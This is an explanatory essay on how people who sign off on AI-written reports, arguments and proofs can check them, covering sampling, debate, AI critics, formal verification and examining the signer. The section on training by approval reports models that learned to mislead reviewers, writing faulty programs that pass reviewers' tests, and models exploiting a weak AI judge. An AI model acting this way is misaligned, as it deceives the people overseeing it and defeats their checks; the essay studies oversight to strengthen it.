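People who rarely find anything may miss targets because they stop looking sooner or because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider mind wandering the main cause.

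Nearly all of this research concerns images, such as X-rays, rather than long reports. The closest evidence comes from checking identity documents, where people judge whether two faces match. In *You shall not pass*, people made more mistakes on whichever was rarer, matches or mismatches, even when the rarer kind made up a fifth of the cases. Reviewers of AI documents seem likely to behave similarly, but nobody appears to have measured how large the effect is for them.

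A more accurate AI system can therefore lower its reviewers' detection rate. Suppose the system gets 300 of the 3,000 statements wrong, and a reviewer who checks them all catches 90 per cent of the errors, leaving 30. A better system gets only 30 wrong, but the reviewer becomes less attentive after reading so many correct statements, catches 70 per cent of the errors and leaves nine. The finished report has far fewer errors than before, but a firm that assumed its reviewer still caught 90 per cent would expect only three. With a smaller improvement in the system, the report could get worse. If the system gets 200 statements wrong and the reviewer catches 80 per cent, 40 errors remain instead of 30.

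The detection rate can also fall without any lapse of attention. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who checks each draft only for as long as it is worthwhile. Finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten minutes, and missing it wastes ten hours. If 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, the reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each draft, and 0.85 per cent of drafts go out with an error. If the AI system improves so that only 2 per cent contain an error, the reviewer spends about four minutes on each. The reviewer then catches about 58 per cent of the errors instead of 92 per cent, so 0.85 per cent of drafts still go out with an error.

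This is a model, not an observation of real reviewers, but other research supports the same conclusion. Bastani and Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI gives people less reason to make an effort.

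Telling people to look harder hasn't worked well. Showing searchers which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help, and neither did making them wait before answering, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Adding targets did help. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, and gave some of them extra images that always contained a T, with immediate feedback. These students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary images. Airports do something similar when they project fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

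A firm could likewise plant known errors in AI-written reports and remove them before release. But in a second experiment with two targets, students improved mainly at finding the target that appeared more often in the extra images. So planting wrong dates probably would not help a reviewer notice that a report has misread a contract. An earlier test of extra targets also produced more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

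### Checking a random sample

A reviewer with ten hours instead of 100 can check 300 of the report's 3,000 statements, chosen at random. If all 300 are right, the reviewer can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of the statements, or about 30 in the whole report, are wrong. This is because, if 1 per cent were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

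Lijo gives the general formula. After *k* clean checks, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), which is close to 3 divided by *k*. For 300 checks it comes to 0.99 per cent. (The exact bound for a report of this length is slightly lower, about 28 errors, because the reviewer has already cleared a tenth of it.)

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If not, the bound has to rise:

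| Share of errors in the sample that the reviewer would catch | Upper bound on the error rate | Upper bound on errors in the report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0% | 30 |
| 70% | 1.4% | 43 |
| One-third | 3.0% | 90 |

The doctors in the previous section caught one-third of the planted errors. A reviewer who compares one statement at a time with its source should do better, and the firm can test this by planting errors in the sample. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that such a test must also count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

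If the reviewer finds one error among the 300, the best estimate for the whole report is about ten errors, and the upper bound rises to about 47. The reviewer should find out what caused the error, since the same cause may have produced others, rather than just correct it and call the sample clean.

Sampling individual statements from across the report is safer than sampling whole pages, because AI errors may come in clusters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an AI agent can keep an early error and reuse it, so that one mistake affects several later steps. In the worst case, the statements on each page are either all right or all wrong. Checking 30 pages with ten statements each then amounts to only 30 independent checks, not 300, and a clean result leaves an upper bound on the error rate of 9.5 per cent, or about 285 errors.

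Sampling can reliably show that a report isn't full of errors, but not that it contains hardly any. If one wrong statement would ruin the deal, a sample of 300 of the report's 3,000 statements has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. To have a 95 per cent chance of including it, the reviewer would have to check 2,850 statements, which takes 95 hours, only five fewer than checking them all.

The audit partner whose AI agent left 199,960 journal entries unflagged has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Even if a random sample of 300 contained no improper entries, there could still be about 2,000 among the rest. If the only improper ones were the finance manager's 12 entries for maintenance, the sample would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including any of them. The team would need to sample about 44,000 entries to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. For rare fraud, a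 targeted test such as the comparison with the previous year's maintenance costs makes more sense.

Samples become more useful when a firm combines them. If reviewers check 300 random statements in each of ten reports and find no errors, the 3,000 clean checks together put the upper bound on the error rate for that kind of report at about 0.1 per cent, or three errors per report. But this holds only if the reports are alike and the AI system hasn't changed. If the firm switches to a new model or reviews a report on an unfamiliar industry, it has to start the count again.

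### Checking the decisions that drive the result

A random sample is as likely to include a trivial date as the main valuation, so the reviewer should also choose some statements deliberately. Suppose the report values the company at $90 million, and about 60 of the 3,000 statements largely determine that figure. These include statements about how many customers renew their contracts, how fast costs are rising and what a pending lawsuit might cost. Checking all 60 thoroughly, at ten minutes each, takes another ten hours.

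The reviewer can find them by working backwards from the conclusion and asking how much the valuation would change if each input were different. If a fall in renewals from 90 to 80 per cent would cut the valuation to $70 million, the renewal rate deserves a close look. The reviewer can leave the rent until later if moving the head office would change the valuation by only $50,000. Making these judgments takes much the same understanding that a signer needs anyway.

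The weakness is that a reviewer can miss the decision that mattered. A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would nearly always have broken email viewing. The team noticed only after accepting the code. A reviewer who focused on the change's stated purpose would have found that it worked. The switch from one rod to two at the Hyatt Regency also looked like a detail.

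The reviewer also shouldn't let the AI system alone choose which parts are important. In the same survey, a quarter of the developers who answered questions about using AI for review had it rank the changes within a submission. Its ranking may be a reasonable place to start, but a system that didn't identify a choice as risky when making it may not rank that choice highly either. Checking 60 chosen statements as well as 300 random ones gives some protection, because the random sample can reveal errors where the reviewer didn't expect them.

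### Reviewing while the work is under way

An early mistake takes less time to fix before other work depends on it. Suppose the system assumes that every customer's contract renews automatically, and 400 later figures rely on this. A reviewer who sees the assumption on the first day can correct it in two minutes, but one who finds it in the finished report has to have all 400 figures recalculated and then check them.

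In a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Intervening that often is hard to keep up for long work. If a report takes 2,000 steps and a person spends three minutes on every tenth one, the interruptions alone take ten hours, spread across the whole run. People who approve 200 steps in a row, nearly all of them fine, are also likely to stop checking carefully. It would be better to pause for review at a few points where the system makes an assumption that later work depends on, provided somebody can identify those points in advance.

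Approving a plan doesn't show that the system followed it, so the finished work still needs checks. But the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated moving review work earlier among the most helpful measures, including asking authors to check their own changes before submitting them. These self-checks rely on authors understanding what they submit. Among developers who could compare, 49 per cent said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26 per cent said this happened less often.

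### Reading an AI summary

Reading a ten-page summary instead of a 300-page report saves time, but it may raise the reviewer's confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested how well people could check the work of an AI agent that browses the web. In the first study, 12 people used the agent's running summaries and a list of its actions. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

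The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. These studies are small, but the pattern resembles the effect of the persuasive explanations in the previous section. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A summary makes almost any process look reasonable because it leaves out the steps where things went wrong.

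Omissions are a particular problem. If the report never mentions that the company's largest customer is about to leave, no summary of the report will mention it either. Asking another AI system what is missing may not help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven that none of them caught were places where Litvak had deleted information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy did not fix it. (The next section covers AI critics more generally.)

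A summary can still help a reviewer decide which parts of the report itself to read. But using AI for review doesn't appear to have solved the problem of volume. Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey mostly said that AI had made their reviews better and faster, yet those who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. The most likely reason is that people with more to review are more inclined to use AI.

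### Limiting how much people may submit

An organisation can also limit the AI work it accepts for signature to what its reviewers can check. Unlike the other remedies, this lets the signer check everything. A signer who spends two minutes on each statement and has 20 hours a week for checking can check 600 statements a week, or one 3,000-statement report every five weeks.

Some institutions have introduced such limits. In 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, restricted each person to two submissions a month. Reviewers of AI-written code also set limits. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 51 per cent of reviewers said they put off reviewing very large changes that the author had not divided into clear parts, and 42 per cent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

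Limiting the number or length of documents encourages people to write longer ones or split them up. Naito therefore proposes limiting the total workload, which an institution would estimate from features that anyone can count. A patent application with 50 claims and 80 cited references would use far more of the limit than one with three claims. The institution could then decide whether to review a document without first judging its content, but the counts wouldn't measure how difficult each page is.

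Limits also keep out good work. If a company can review only ten AI-written safety analyses a month, the eleventh may be the one that would have prevented an accident. Naito's proposal would still let work beyond the limit through after a wait, arguing that a right to submit work is not a right to have it dealt with immediately. Naito accepts that making people wait has ethical drawbacks. People with money can still pay to get more through, and an institution under pressure can raise its own limit. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed figures, work typically overwhelms reviewers three years later under the proposal than it would if institutions only added reviewers. That advantage usually disappears if the limit loses its effect within about six years.

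### What a signer can truthfully affirm after a sample

Suppose the signer of the 3,000-statement report has checked the random sample of 300 and the 60 statements behind the valuation, and found no errors. She could truthfully write:

"I checked 300 statements, chosen at random from the 3,000 in this report, and found no errors. I also checked the 60 I judged most important to the valuation. I did not check the others."

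She could add that if 1 per cent or more of the statements were wrong, a sample of this size would have contained an error at least 95 per cent of the time. She might not have noticed that error, so she should also give her detection rate if the firm has measured it. She couldn't say that she is 95 per cent sure the report contains no errors, because a report with 10 or 20 errors could have produced the same sample.

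She would mislead readers by writing "I have reviewed this report" if she had read only those 360 statements. But reading is much quicker than checking. At three minutes a page, she could read all 300 pages in 15 hours. Adding the 20 hours of checks makes 35 hours instead of 100, and she could then honestly say that she had read the whole report and checked part of it. A chief financial officer has less choice about what to say, because the wording of a section 302 certification is fixed.

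In terms of the opening section's five claims, the sample gives her reasonable grounds to believe that the great majority of the statements are right, and working backwards from the valuation should let her explain and defend it. Whether this would count as a reasonable investigation under section 11 depends on what she left out. If her sample missed the company's largest contract and she never opened it, she would be in much the same position as Grant in *BarChris*, and the sampling arithmetic would be a weak defence.

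## Reviewing AI work that is too hard for the signer to follow

A reviewer with another 80 hours could finish checking a long report, but extra time may not help with a short argument they can't follow. Suppose an AI system writes a five-page argument that the fuel in a gas-cooled reactor will stay below 1,600 degrees Celsius if the cooling fails. The officer who signs the licence application is a competent engineer and can read the argument in 15 minutes, but she can't tell whether the twelfth step follows from the eleventh.

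Sampling doesn't help her either. If a sample from 3,000 separate statements has no errors, that limits how many of the others could be wrong, but one wrong step can ruin a 40-step argument. Checking the 35 steps she understands isn't enough, because any mistake may well be in the other five.

### How training on approval makes wrong answers convincing

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the model is trained further to give answers that this program scores highly. This rewards answers that look right to the raters, so on hard questions a model can raise its score by making its wrong answers look better.

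In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often reviewers accepted wrong work from two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent, and the share of wrong programs rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent, although the models' accuracy barely improved.

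Reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in their own set. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed both those tests and the reviewers' tests. These programs were also harder to read, which made reviewers more dependent on testing. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become lazy.

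The models were tiny by current standards, and the reward for programs was deliberately designed to imitate hasty reviewers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often. But newer research has found a similar problem with AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which models trained to argue before a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. It also cites another 2026 study, in which training through debate reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

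An audit firm could recreate the problem by tuning its drafting model on memos its partners approved. The model would learn to write whatever persuades partners, and their approval would be least informative for the memos they couldn't follow.

### AI critics

One remedy is to have a second model look for flaws. This can help because judging an objection is often much easier than thinking of it. Suppose the second model reports that the reactor argument treats three cooling panels as failing independently, although all three draw on one water tank. The officer can check a drawing for the shared tank in five minutes, even if she can't follow the mathematics.

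AI critics can be good at finding such flaws. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and related journals. The AI reviewers' criticisms were correct, significant and well supported more often than those of the top-rated human reviewers. But the scientists only rated the criticisms, so the study doesn't show whether reading them would help anyone make a better decision.

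McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to testing that in 2024, with a model trained to criticise code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) points out that a critic also affects where people look. If a critic raises nine objections and the officer resolves them all, she may feel sure of the argument even though the critic missed a tenth problem. Asking more critics may add less than she expects, because the AI reviewers in the scientists' study repeated one another far more than the human reviewers did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that people are hard to help once they have seen an answer from an AI system they know is usually right.

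Some objections are as hard to judge as the argument itself. If the critic and the first model disagree about whether step 12 misuses a theorem, the officer has to choose between two claims she can't assess.

### Debate between models

Researchers designed debate for this situation. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage even when the judge knows less than either debater.

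Carro and colleagues tested debate on non-experts, about half of whom started with a false belief about the subject. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three short turns each. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one statement, which was false half the time, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19.

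Debate helped, but not nearly enough to justify signing off on a reactor. In a larger pool of participants, 61.3 per cent were right after reading a debate, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A quarter of the judgements that people rated at 85 or more out of 100 for confidence were wrong. Combining the votes of small groups, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent, while letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Weaker AI models were unreliable judges, and some did worse after a debate than before it.

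The officer also has a harder task than these judges, who chose between one true statement and one false one. Both of her debaters could be wrong about step 12. According to earlier work that Carro and colleagues review, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate may also work less well as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which debate outperformed the other methods tested, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

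Debate between models probably helps a signer more by showing what a disagreement depends on than by settling it. If both models agree that step 12 holds only if the panels have separate water tanks, she can check the drawing without judging which model argues better.

### Reasoning that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A small model learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the small model would accept and, in a "sneaky" role, wrong solutions that would fool it. The small model then trained on both kinds, which made it harder to fool.

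As training went on, people working under time limits got better at checking the helpful solutions but worse at checking the sneaky ones. Training only for correct answers could make solutions harder to follow. Rewarding clarity therefore seems useful, but only alongside correctness, and the same skills could help a model mislead people into accepting a wrong answer.

The researchers could reward correctness directly because school problems have known answers. It is uncertain how well the training would carry over to a new reactor argument, where nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

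Readable reasoning may not be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. This matters less if the signer can check every step, because a valid argument supports its conclusion however the model found it. But some arguments may have no version that a person could realistically read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, made with Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge instead published about 17 million lines of computer code, and within a day other people had confirmed with a proof checker that the code proved the hypothesis.

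### What a proof checker does

A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq, tests whether every step of a proof written in an unambiguous formal language follows from earlier steps under fixed logical rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI system makes up nonsense while writing such a proof, because the checker will reject it. The signer therefore doesn't have to follow the proof or trust its author.

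Proof checkers can have bugs too. Lean has had one that could undermine its proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Torres lists four things that Buzzard wants people to check in an AI-written proof. Software can do most of the checking for three of them: that the code compiles, that it proves the intended theorem, and that it doesn't depend on a bug in the checker. The fourth is whether the formal statement means the same as the original mathematical claim, which only someone who understands both can judge.

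### The proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work used to take experts years. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). At one second a line, reading them would take 50,000 hours.

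The libraries already had "fuzz tests", small programs that feed a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can't try every input, because even ten bytes of data can take about a million billion billion values, and only one of them might cause a crash. Claude proved that each of 239 test programs would finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes.

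Suppose a hospital wants to use one of these libraries to open medical scans, and an engineer has to sign that it is safe. She can't read the proof, but she can read the statement it proves and compare each condition with the hospital's system:

| Condition of the proof | What the engineer should ask |
|---|---|
| The input is under 64 megabytes | Are any of our scans larger? |
| The program is one of the 239 tested | Does our software use parts of the library that the test program never touches? |
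| The program runs on a RISC-V processor, a particular chip design | Do our computers use Intel chips, which run different compiled code? |
| It runs as a single thread, doing one task at a time | Will our system open several scans at once? |
| Linux behaves as the model assumes, with a fixed amount of memory | Is our operating system different, or could it run out of memory? |
| The proof concerns this exact version of the code | Did Claude fix a bug before proving it, and do we have the fix? |

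If the hospital uses Intel chips, the proof doesn't cover its system, though it is still some evidence that the library's code is sound. The engineer could ask for a new proof or for ordinary tests on those chips. If the scans are usually 40 megabytes but occasionally 100, the hospital could reject the larger files or open them with different software.

She also has to notice what the statement leaves out. A library that turned every scan into a blank image could satisfy it, because that is not a crash. If a missed tumour is the main danger, the engineer needs other evidence that the images are right. An engineer who can explain all this understands what the proof guarantees, even if she understands none of its 180 million lines.

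### When a valid proof proves the wrong thing

A formal statement can look right but mean something different from the claim it translates. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. But the system's translation made *x* a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated claim was provable even though the original was false.

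Such mistakes seem to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal statements compiled but only 60.5 per cent faithfully expressed the original mathematics. A signer who knew only that the code had compiled would often be wrong about what it meant.

People make these errors too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), a critical review of a cryptography library, reported that the library's formal specification computed a different function from the one in the official standard. The developers had also told the proof tool to accept the match between code and specification without proof. Completing that proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong specification. Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, which develops the library, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the company had started revising its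 documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely.

Other bugs lie outside what a proof covers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. One of its main theorems was that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, which would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged. In 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it found one in the Lean software that runs the program, which the proof had assumed to be correct. It also found a way to crash an unverified part of the program.

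For this reason, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to say which properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". People still need to review the definitions and the model of the machine, though not the proof.

The specifications that people have to trust can be much shorter than the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the security of code from the messaging app Signal. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model, which one expert could review in about 11 weeks at a minute a line. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the result would still cover only one-to-one messaging in a small test program, not Signal's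 whole library.

Most signed work can't be written as a formal proof. A computer can check that the figures in a company's accounts add up, or that a beam meets a stated load limit. But whether the accounts give a fair picture, or whether a drug suits a particular patient, depends on judgements that nobody has managed to turn into precise rules.

### Whether an AI checker is like a human specialist

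A signer who can't follow an argument would normally ask a specialist. The signer could use an AI critic in much the same way, but audit rules almost certainly don't treat it as a specialist, and the reasons for trusting it are quite different.

A consulting engineer's degree, licence and reputation are indirect evidence that she will judge a particular argument well. A firm can test an AI critic more directly by planting errors in 200 similar arguments. If the critic finds 170, the firm probably knows more about its detection rate than about any consultant's. But that result may not apply after the critic is updated, or to a new kind of argument, where the signer most needs help.

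Consultants and critics also differ in independence. A consultant may hesitate to upset the company that pays her. A critic has no fee to lose, but it may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the argument. This can happen even if the critic comes from another developer, because the two models may have learned from much the same data.

The largest difference between a human consultant and an AI critic is liability. A consultant who approves a bad argument can lose her licence and be sued by anyone harmed. This gives her a reason to admit that a question is outside her field or that she needs another week. An AI critic faces neither risk, and its developer may limit its own liability by contract, so the signer may have to bear alone a loss that a human consultant could have shared.

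A proof checker is more like a measuring instrument than a specialist. It follows fixed rules, and anyone who doubts the result can run it again. The hospital's engineer can reasonably trust it even though it has no licence or insurance. But deciding whether the proved statement covers what the hospital needs takes judgement, and she may still want a human specialist to make that decision and sign it.

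### What the signer can still understand

The reactor officer may never understand step 12, but she can still understand what the argument proves. The 1,600-degree limit applies to the hottest part of the fuel. If the argument proves only that the average stays below 1,450 degrees, and the hottest part can be 200 degrees above the average, the fuel could exceed the limit and reach nearly 1,650.

She can also understand the assumptions. Suppose the argument requires the cooling panels to remove at least two megawatts of heat. She should know who measured their capacity and what would happen if dust reduced it to 1.8 megawatts. She may need a simulation to calculate the new temperature, but she should know to ask for one. She should also check that the assumptions can be true together, since the false claim about 3ˣ passed a proof checker only because its assumption was impossible.

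An argument's limits are usually easier to follow than its mathematics. This argument might cover a failed pump but not an earthquake that breaks the panels. If so, the signer needs separate evidence about earthquakes before she certifies that the fuel is safe.

Finally, she can understand what would happen if the argument were wrong. Overheated fuel could release radioactive material, and nobody could undo the release. She should therefore want evidence that doesn't depend on the same reasoning, such as a conventional simulation or a physical test of the panels.

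All this could give her reasonable grounds for signing, but she still couldn't explain why the conclusion follows from the assumptions. For a decision that could kill people, she should look for a simpler argument that she can defend. Suppose the AI system's argument would let the reactor run at 200 megawatts, while a rough calculation with a wide safety margin supports only 170. Running at 170 would cut output by 15 per cent, but the officer could explain for herself why the fuel wouldn't overheat.

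## Testing whether the signer understood

A signer who can say what an argument proves, what it assumes and what would follow if it were wrong understands a good deal about it. But other people can't tell from her signature whether she can do this, and her own opinion of how well she understood is not much better evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that did programming tasks and sometimes left hidden defects in its code. They were often highly confident while missing the defects. Some made only generic checks, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it.

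An examiner can test a signer by asking her to explain the work, predict what would change it, answer questions about it, reproduce part of it, or find errors planted in it. The AI-written report on a company that a client wants to buy can illustrate all five tests. It values the company at $90 million, of which $50 million is buildings and cash. The other $40 million is the value of the existing customers, who bring in $4 million of profit a year. Each year 90 per cent of them renew, so the average customer stays for ten years (1 ÷ 0.1). Ignoring interest, ten years of $4 million makes $40 million.

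### Explaining the work unaided

The easiest test to run is to ask the signer to state the main conclusion and the reasons for it in her own words, without AI. This takes perhaps 15 minutes, and the examiner needs to know the report only moderately well. It shows whether she can pick out the few facts that support the conclusion from the hundreds that don't matter.

"Unaided" should mean that the signer can use the report but not AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* similarly lets candidates use the plant's manuals in the practical test, but it limits how much they can search them and requires them to know some things from memory, such as the first steps in an emergency. Likewise, a signer needn't remember the figure on page 212, but she should know roughly where to find it and what the report uses it for.

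This test is also the easiest to game. A model can write a clear two-minute explanation for the signer to memorise, and "the average customer stays ten years" sounds the same whether she worked it out or learned it by heart. It also favours confident speakers. A nervous engineer answering in her second language may understand more than a fluent executive, so the examiner should give her time and repeat her answer back to check he has understood it.

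### Predicting what would change

A memorised explanation is less useful when the examiner changes one of the inputs. He might ask what the company would be worth if 95 per cent of customers renewed. The signer writes down her answer before somebody reruns the valuation.

The right answer is $130 million. With one customer in 20 leaving each year, the average customer stays for 20 years, so the customers are worth $80 million instead of $40 million. A signer who has only read the report may remember that the value falls to $70 million if renewals drop to 80 per cent. She might reason that a ten-point drop lowers the value by $20 million, so a five-point rise should add $10 million, and answer $100 million. Her mistake shows that she knows two of the report's results but not how it calculates them.

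Predictions test the second half of the opening section's definition of understanding, and scoring them takes little judgement. Checking one takes a few minutes if somebody can rerun the calculation, but could take days if the work depends on a large simulation. The examiner should ask for a rough size as well as a direction, because someone guessing "up", "down" or "no change" will be right about a third of the time.

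A signer can prepare by asking an AI system for a table of results under different inputs. To make the table less useful, the examiner can change two inputs together, or change one that has no effect. For example, if the company's rival moves its head office, the valuation should not change, and a signer who feels obliged to find an effect probably doesn't know what the figure depends on.

### Answering an examiner's questions

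An examiner who can ask follow-up questions can press someone on a vague answer until they either explain it clearly or show that they can't. Florida's engineering board can question an engineer about a design they have already sealed, whereas nuclear and aviation regulators question people before licensing them.

A candidate for a licence to operate a US nuclear reactor must score at least 80 per cent in a written examination, then carry out up to 15 tasks in front of an examiner and run a simulated plant. The examiner may ask follow-up questions about any task, and the answers must confirm that the candidate understands the system, so doing the task correctly is not always enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tells examiners not to give answers away through tone of voice or body language.

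Pilots answer oral questions throughout their practical test, according to CFI Notebook's *Airman Certification Standards*. For some topics, they only have to describe or explain. For others, the examiner gives them a situation and they have to apply what they know to it. In an example from SAFE, an association of flight instructors, the candidate is flying to a wedding with parents who are bringing a 50-pound set of dishes. The dishes are presumably there to test whether the candidate includes them in the aircraft's weight without a reminder. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Airman Certification Standards and Practical Test Standards for Airmen* (2024) made the standards for these tests part of the agency's licensing rules.

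Questions about the company report can work in the same way. The ones on the left of this table need only memory:

| Recall | Understanding | A good answer to the second question |
|---|---|---|
| What are the existing customers worth? | Why are they worth ten times their yearly profit, and not five times? | One in ten leaves each year, so the average customer stays ten years. |
| What renewal rate does the report use? | One customer brings in a quarter of the profit. Does the 90 per cent rate tell you that it will stay? | No. Losing it would cut the valuation by $10 million, even if the others renewed as usual. |
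| Where does the renewal rate come from? | Most customers had three-year contracts during the period measured. Does that matter? | Yes. They couldn't leave, so the rate may drop when the contracts end. |
| Does the report support a price of $85 million? | How low could the renewal rate be before $85 million was too much? | About 88.6 per cent, so there is little room for error. |
| How much are the buildings and cash worth? | If property prices rose by 10 per cent, which parts of the valuation would change? | Only the buildings. |
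| Which risks does the report list? | What would you want to know that the report doesn't tell you? | Any sensible omission, with a reason why it would affect the price. |

Recall questions are still useful because they quickly expose someone who never opened the report. But any question meant to test understanding becomes a recall question once signers have seen it. A signer who has heard from a colleague that the answer is 88.6 per cent can give it without doing the arithmetic, so the examiner should change the price each time.

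Even a careful regulator's examinations can include old questions that don't fit the plant. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) examined 96 questions on basic science and equipment from 14 licensing examinations and found flaws in nine. In one examination, four of the six questions on basic science came from an old question bank, and nobody had adapted them to the plant. Another question from the bank concerned a broken temperature sensor, but the sensors at that plant had a more complex circuit and responded differently. The regulator nonetheless judged the examinations it had audited to be valid.

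The main drawback is the time it takes the examiner, who has to understand the report well enough to tell a good but unexpected answer from a confident but wrong one. For a 300-page report, that could easily take a day. An examiner who hasn't done this work will tend to accept whatever sounds right, which is the fault they are supposed to be looking for in the signer.

### Reproducing a part

The signer can also rebuild one result from the original data. Under North Carolina's guidelines, engineers should be able to do this for a whole AI-produced design, but rebuilding a single well-chosen part can reveal a lot about whether the signer understood the work.

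For the company report, the examiner might give the signer last year's customer list and this year's, and ask for the renewal rate. Both lists contain 200 names, but 20 of this year's customers are new, so 180 of the original customers renewed and the rate is 90 per cent. A signer who compares only the totals will conclude that everyone stayed. The exercise takes half an hour and tests whether she knows what the renewal rate, the most important number in the report, measures.

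Reproducing a result shows that the signer can carry out a method, but not that she knows why it is the right one. She could follow the steps and get 90 per cent without seeing why the three-year contracts matter. The test is also weak if she chooses which part to reproduce, or if she reruns the AI system's own file and repeats its mistakes.

Nuclear examiners guard against both problems. Some of their tasks require the candidate to use an alternative method. Examiners don't confirm whether a proposed step is right, even where plant operators would normally check one another's work. A candidate who simulates closing a valve has to describe turning the wheel clockwise and watching the stem move inward until it resists. Pointing at the valve and saying that it is closed earns no credit. A signer who says "I would verify the renewal rate" should likewise have to say which list she would open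 and what she would count.

### Finding planted errors

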